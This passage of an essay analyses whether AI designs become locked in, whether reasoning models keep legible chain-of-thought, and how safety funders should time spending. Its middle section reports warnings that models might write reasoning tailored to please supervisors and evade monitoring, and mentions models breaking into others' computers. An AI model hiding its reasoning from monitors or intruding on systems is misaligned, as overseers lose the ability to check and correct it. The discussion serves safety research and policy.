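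Yann LeCun wants a more complete replacement. He argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and in late 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company to build systems that would learn from video and other observations to predict what will happen next in the world, without predicting every detail. The company's founding shows that investors still consider the choice of design open. If one of the largest developers moved its main product to such a system, that would be stronger evidence.

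Developers adopted reasoning models and hybrids to get better or cheaper AI, so these examples don't prove that a safer design could win. But they show that companies can change training methods within months when there is enough to gain. Scientist AI would mainly change training and use, and the guaranteed-safe-AI agenda would mainly add checks around a system. Neither obviously needs new chips, so both depend less on the layers that have barely changed.

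Capital spending is weaker evidence of lock-in than it is often taken to be. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, much of it on data centres and chips. Puffert calls the durability of equipment the least interesting cause of lock-in, because the lock-in ends when the equipment wears out. Companies replace chips every few years, and buildings and power lines will work equally well with any design.

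Rapid growth also makes today's equipment less important. If spending grew by 77% again in each of the next two years, the equipment these companies bought in 2025 and 2026 would make up about a quarter of what they had bought by the end of 2028, and they could choose different chips for the rest. Growth that fast is unlikely to last, and when it slows, old equipment will matter more.

Railways are a better guide to what might last. Puffert notes that the most common track gauge comes from the coal tramways near Newcastle where the engineer George Stephenson had worked. None of the original track or trains is still in use, but the gauge lasted because railways replaced them piece by piece, and each new piece had to fit the others. AI companies also depend on parts that have to work together, including programming tools, trained engineers and customers' software. These could keep a design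 in place after every chip from 2026 has been scrapped.

### Reasoning that people can read

Developers may settle much sooner whether reasoning models will keep writing out their working in ordinary language. This makes the models easier to monitor, but developers did not plan it as a safety feature. A transformer can do only a limited amount of calculation before it produces the next word, so on a hard problem it has to write down intermediate steps and read them back.

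In July 2025, Tomek Korbak and about 40 other researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called the ability to monitor AI models' written reasoning a "new and fragile" opportunity. They warned that models might stop writing clearly if developers rewarded only correct answers, and that training the reasoning itself to look good might teach models to write what their supervisors want to see. Developers could also build models that pass numbers instead of words from one step to the next, which might be faster. Meta researchers had already demonstrated this with a small model in December 2024. Korbak and his colleagues asked developers to measure how well people can monitor each model's reasoning and to consider the results when deciding how to train and release it. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitoring had become less reliable.

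The release example gives a rough estimate of this. If reading a model's reasoning works as well as the 90% test, it is worth 4.6. If a new design lowered the share of unsafe models caught this way to 60%, with the same false alarms, that value would fall to 2.8, so the design would have to be at least 1.8 better in other ways to make up for the loss. But if two-thirds of the harm from an unsafe model falls on other people, a company that counts only its own losses would switch for a gain of just 0.6.

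Toby Ord thinks governments or companies should ban unmonitorable reasoning immediately. He considers it extraordinarily lucky that reasoning is readable, and says research that removes this readability for a significant gain in capability could be among the most harmful ever done. He also thinks researchers could come to see such work as wrong, as most biologists see human cloning, and would then not need constant policing. Companies already seem reluctant to give up readable reasoning, and he believes the norm will become harder to break the longer it lasts.

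If he is right, the norm also has increasing returns. While every leading company keeps its models' reasoning readable, one that stops will stand out and may face criticism from its own staff. If two or three stop and gain a large advantage, the others will be under pressure to follow. They could go back later, but this would get harder as they built faster products on the new design. A study of how much safety readable reasoning provides would therefore be worth far more now than after the first company has switched.

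A ban would be hard to write. Every transformer already does some calculation between one word and the next, so the rule would have to say how much a model may do before it writes something down. Even a strict limit would not guarantee that the words accurately reflect what the model is doing. The rule could also require developers to test how accurate the words are and publish the results, which would reveal a gradual decline in accuracy that a ban on one type of design would miss.

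### Why a late finding might still be useful

Some findings carry over from one AI design to another. Learning from human feedback, for example, worked for video games and later for language models. Tests of what a system can do, rules for reporting incidents and ways to detect cheating in training may also carry over, but a detailed map of how one transformer stores facts probably would not. A team that expects to report late can make its findings more likely to stay useful by choosing questions that do not depend on the current design.

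The timing of AI progress also affects which designs people will want. A ten-year study of an alternative design is likely to be useful only if AI takes more than ten years to transform the world. One likely reason for such a delay is that today's methods stopped improving, in which case developers would be looking for something new. Suppose there is a 50% chance that progress is fast and the design becomes fixed before the study is finished. Developers would be willing to switch 60% of the time if progress is slow, but only 10% of the time if it is fast. The chance that the alternative is both ready in time and adopted is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. Multiplying the 50% by the average willingness to switch, 35%, would give only 17.5% and undervalue the research.

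Replacing the current approach could also make AI more dangerous. In a research note for Forethought, MacAskill and Taylor suggest that this approach might be unusually safe. Models learn from a huge amount of human writing before any other training, so they already understand human values well when developers start teaching them how to behave. A system that had learned only by playing strategy games would be much harder to teach. They add that if superintelligence comes soon, it will probably come from the current approach.

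If they are right, lock-in might protect people from a worse design. But understanding human values is different from acting on them, and models that had read that text still broke into other organisations' computers in 2026. The current approach has also moved away from its safest feature, because reinforcement learning now plays a larger part in training than it did in the first chatbots. Research on alternatives can also show which ones are worse, and that information is useful only before a developer adopts one.

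### How to tell when the choice has closed

The extra computing an alternative needs to match the best transformer would better show whether developers are locked in than the transformer's market share, since they would also use the transformer if it were simply the best design. If an alternative needs twice as much computing in 2026, four times as much in 2027 and eight times as much in 2028, switching is becoming harder, just as B fell further behind with each sale of A. If it continues to need about twice as much, a late finding could still lead developers to switch.

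Suppose independent testers found that a new design matched the leading models in ability, cost about the same to run and caused much less harm, but no large developer adopted it in its next two or three generations of models. That would be the clearest evidence that AI design had become fixed in practice, even if the chips could run the new design well. One company's refusal would be much weaker evidence, because that company might have its own reasons.

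The sign to watch for with readable reasoning is whether developers can still go back to it. A company that releases a model with unreadable reasoning could keep training a readable version and publish the difference in performance. While that difference is small, a regulator could require the readable version without much disruption. If the company stops training the readable version, or its customers' products no longer work with it, a later study showing that people need to be able to read a model's reasoning will probably come too late.

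## When funders have to decide

AI developers may be stuck with one design for decades, but a charitable funder can set a new budget every year. If it spends too little on AI safety in 2027, it can spend more in 2028, and a study that arrives in between can still inform the second budget. Individual grants are harder to correct, because the funder cannot get the money back once an organisation has paid its staff. Money the funder kept may also be useless later if the people it would have paid have taken other jobs or the decision they hoped to influence has already been made.

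### A model of when to spend

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this choice for a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety. Each year the funder can spend on research, on gaining influence over how people develop AGI, or on neither. Unspent money earns a return. Doubling a year's spending buys less than twice as much research or influence, and influence gets more expensive as more people compete for it.

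Research and influence together determine how prepared people are when AGI arrives. The funder looks for the spending schedule that gives the highest value of

$$U = \int_0^{\infty} p(t)\, S(t)\, e^{-\delta t}\, dt$$

Here *p*(*t*) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time *t*, and *S*(*t*) is the chance that it goes well, given how prepared people are by then. The discount rate *δ* is 2% a year and mainly allows for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless.

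As preparation increases, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, rising little at first, then steeply, then little again. A funder with little money may do best to save until it can afford enough preparation to reach the steep part. *U* was 0.32 with the $4 billion that Cook and Corlouer assumed, 0.09 with a tenth of that, and 0.67 with ten times as much.

The next table gives the average share of its money that the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030.

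| Difficulty of making AGI go well | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures for the hard case in different places. A hard problem is a reason to spend faster if AGI is close, and to save if it is far away. Funders were then spending at most 3% a year, below every figure in the table.

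The model can also include a "fire alarm", a moment when the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive and spends what it has left. If the alarm lets the funder spend 10% of its money over six months, *U* rises by 36%. If it lets the funder spend 20% over a year, *U* rises by 56%. These gains are probably too high, because they depend on the funder turning a lot of money into useful work within months.

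### What knowing the timeline is worth

Two months later, Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the model to estimate how much a funder gains from better forecasts. He compared a short forecast, with a median of 2027, with a medium one from Metaculus, with a median of 2039. The next table gives *U* for a problem of medium difficulty.

| Schedule the funder follows | If the short forecast is right | If the medium forecast is right |
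|---|---|---|
| Best for the short forecast | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| Best for the medium forecast | 0.178 | 0.172 |

Cook writes in his summary that a funder that moves from near certainty in the medium forecast to near certainty in the short one gains 40%, and that the opposite move gains 20%. But in his table, the first move gains 20% and the second gains 35%. He also writes in his discussion of the results that the greatest gains go to people who are wrongly confident in short timelines, so he probably swapped the two directions in the summary. A funder that wrongly expects AGI soon spends money it can't get back and loses the returns that money would have earned.

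Both percentages describe a funder that has already changed its mind, so they overstate what a study is worth beforehand. A funder that is 95% sure of the medium forecast sees only a 5% chance that research will support the short one, so it would expect learning the right forecast to raise *U* by only about 1%. A funder that thinks the two forecasts equally likely has more to gain. Its expected *U* is 0.175 if it follows the medium schedule, compared with 0.1925 if it could learn which forecast was right before choosing. Perfect information would therefore raise its expected *U* by at most 10%, and by less if a compromise schedule does better than the medium one.

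Cook found that raising the chance of short timelines from 40% to 60% barely changes the best spending schedule. He also thought funders were spending too slowly even for the medium forecast. If so, they should have spent more whichever forecast was right, and they did not need another study of timelines to decide that.

All these results depend on Cook's guesses about returns, costs and difficulty. He expected smaller gains for a funder who chose a schedule that works reasonably well under many assumptions. Cook and Corlouer also admit that their model handles other people's research poorly and keeps diminishing returns fixed over time. A commenter on the forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought a 2% discount rate for other catastrophes was much too high. The commenter also noticed that in a second version of the model, the most intensive work begins after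 the most likely year for AGI to arrive, and asked whether this was a reason to reject the model. It may not be, because most of the probability can lie after that year, as it did in the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord divided by presidential term.

Another model, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, also treats all donors as one but lets them choose a spending rate only once per decade, to keep the calculation manageable. That interval is too long for deciding whether to wait two years for a study.

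### Spending now or waiting for a study

In a simpler example, with invented numbers, a funder has $100 million and can support two approaches to AI safety. Only one works, and the two are equally likely to be the right one. A study will reveal which in two years. If the funder spends $*x* million on the working approach in either period, before or after the study, the benefit is √*x*, so four times the money does twice as much good. Money spent on the other approach achieves nothing. Let *q* be the chance that the funder can still use its money after the study.

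Before the study, the funder should split whatever it spends equally between the approaches. Afterwards it can put everything into the right one. If it spends *s* million now, the expected benefit is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s}{2}} + q\sqrt{100 - s}$$

which is highest when

$$s = \frac{100}{1 + 2q^2}$$

| Chance that money is still usable after the study | Best amount to spend now | Benefit of the best plan | Benefit of keeping everything for later | Amount the study adds |
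|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $33 million | 12.2 | 10.0 | 2.2 |
| 75% | $47 million | 10.3 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 50% | $67 million | 8.7 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| 25% | $89 million | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0.2 |

The last column compares the best plan with what the best plan would be if no study were coming. Spending everything now would bring a benefit of 7.1 for any value of *q*.

Even if the funder is certain that it can use its money later, it should spend a third of it before the study's results arrive, because returns diminish within each period. Organisations can hire only so many good people at once, so $100 million spent in one year achieves less than the same amount spread over several. If the money could achieve just as much when spent all at once later, this funder should wait.

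The study's value falls faster than the chance of using it. In the earlier formula for a single decision on an unknown date, a 50% chance that the decision is still open preserves half of the expected value of sample information (EVSI). Here the same chance preserves only about a third, because a funder who fears that the opportunity will close saves less money to act on the study's findings.

Without diminishing returns, the funder would either spend everything now or keep everything. A dollar spent now has a 50% chance of going to the right approach, and a dollar kept has a chance *q* of being usable, so the funder should wait only if *q* is above 50%. With diminishing returns, it should spend now until the next dollar would do as much expected good if kept. (The square root makes the first dollar in each period extremely valuable, so in this example the funder should always spend something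 now. With a flatter curve, it might be best to wait with everything.)

### How fast funders now decide

Coefficient Giving has sharply increased its spending on AI safety. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion, including $352 million in August, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Its two main reasons are that transformative AI may arrive within a few years and that a wave of new donations may reach the field.

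The second reason, that other donors may bring money later, is also a reason to spend now. Suppose, in the example, that other donors will bring $100 million after the study and put it into the right approach. A funder certain it can spend later should then spend $67 million now instead of $33 million, because its own money would add less later. Coefficient Giving also argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive today is worth more than money arriving in two years. MacAskill and Taylor used a similar point about hiring to suggest that funders concentrate on scenarios closer to 2035. The two positions are compatible if today's grants build organisations that will still be working then.

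One team at Coefficient Giving plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while its other AI teams prepare for a range of dates. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, rounds that closed between April and July were due to produce recommendations between September and November, according to the *ai safety funder bulletin*. If the first round to close was also the first to report, its applicants waited about five months. Under the halving rule, a project aimed at a decision with a median waiting time of 2 years loses about 13% of its value in five months, compared with 1% in 12 days. However, the 12-day grant is an example that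 Coefficient Giving chose to publicise, and the organisation doesn't give an average time.

Faster decisions can also produce more bad grants. A commenter on *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post by a member of Coefficient Giving's AI team, pointed out that the organisation's past grant to OpenAI looks terrible in hindsight. Long grants carry a similar risk. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. A three-year grant lets an organisation hire with confidence, but it leaves the funder less money to redirect if a study in the second year changes the funder's mind.

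The organisation says its main limit is staff time. According to the May post, a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and hiring one fewer usually leaves that money unspent for another year. Another commenter, who has helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was puzzled by this and named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. The post's author replied that a good organisation may lack money because it wants to depend less on Coefficient Giving, its extra work would fall below the funder's standard, it has only recently become able to use more, or nobody has had time to assess it. Only the last reason clearly involves a funder deciding too slowly.

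### What the Anthropic listing has changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The offering and a private sale of shares to other companies brought in about $119.5 billion before fees, according to Anthropic (2026). Almost all of that went to the company, and the rest to shareholders who sold. The possible donations would come from other shares, most of which their owners could not yet sell or give away.

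| Source of donations | Approximate value | When the money can move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable announced |
| Employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts | $70 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Seven founders' pledges of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Partly from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

These figures come from Canelakes (2026), *Voluntary, revocable*. The first two use the share price on 23 November, and the third uses the offer price. As the share price dropped, the combined estimate for the first two fell by $12 billion in four days, about twelve times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety all year. The founders can also change their minds, because their pledges are not legally binding.

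By late November, the listing had therefore changed funders' expectations much more than their budgets. Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story carried by KSL, reports that the founders have not settled on recipients and that charities working on global health and animal welfare also hope for donations. Anthropic has separately given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, but that is the company's own political spending.

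A review of what to fund would be most useful to Anthropic's employees if it came out before spring 2027. They don't have to choose a charity then, though, because they can put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor recommends grants later. Such funds have no annual payout requirement, so a donor could wait for a three-year study before choosing where the money goes, but the best projects might have closed by then. Anthropic's shares will also probably be worth most if AI advances quickly, so the largest donations may come when there is least time to use them.

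Funders can make late money more useful by preparing for it. The Associated Press reports that GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households through mobile phones, has raised investment to supply many more phones in case donations surge. An AI safety funder could similarly train grantmakers and managers before the money arrives. In the spend-or-wait example, if the chance that money is usable later rises from 50% to 75%, the expected benefit rises from 8.7 to 10.3, before counting any new donations. But organisations risk hiring for money that never comes. The head of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animals' welfare, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

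### Signs that funders' deadlines are real

A funder could measure its losses from delay by tracking every strong application, including those it rejected or never had time to assess. It would record when the team applied, when it got an answer, and what happened in between. If 10 of 50 strong teams broke up or missed the decision they wanted to influence while they waited, the funder lost a fifth of its best projects to delay. If most teams instead found money elsewhere and did the same work on time, the delay did little harm.

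Unspent money is harder to interpret. If it is unspent because strong applications are waiting to be read, the funder needs more grantmakers or simpler rules. If the funder has read them all and few were good enough, it should have paid earlier to train researchers and find founders. A funder that is deliberately saving until a study is finished or a clear warning sign appears may have no problem, provided it can say what it expects to learn and how it would spend the money within months of learning it. Funders could publish their reserves each year, broken down by these reasons.

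An experiment would give better evidence on speed. A funder could take applications that look promising after a first reading, randomly choose half for a decision within two weeks, and handle the rest at its normal pace. A year later, outside reviewers who didn't know which group a project was in could judge what each had achieved. If the fast group did better despite including more bad grants, the funder should speed up. If the two groups did equally well, the funder could wait for more information before spending.
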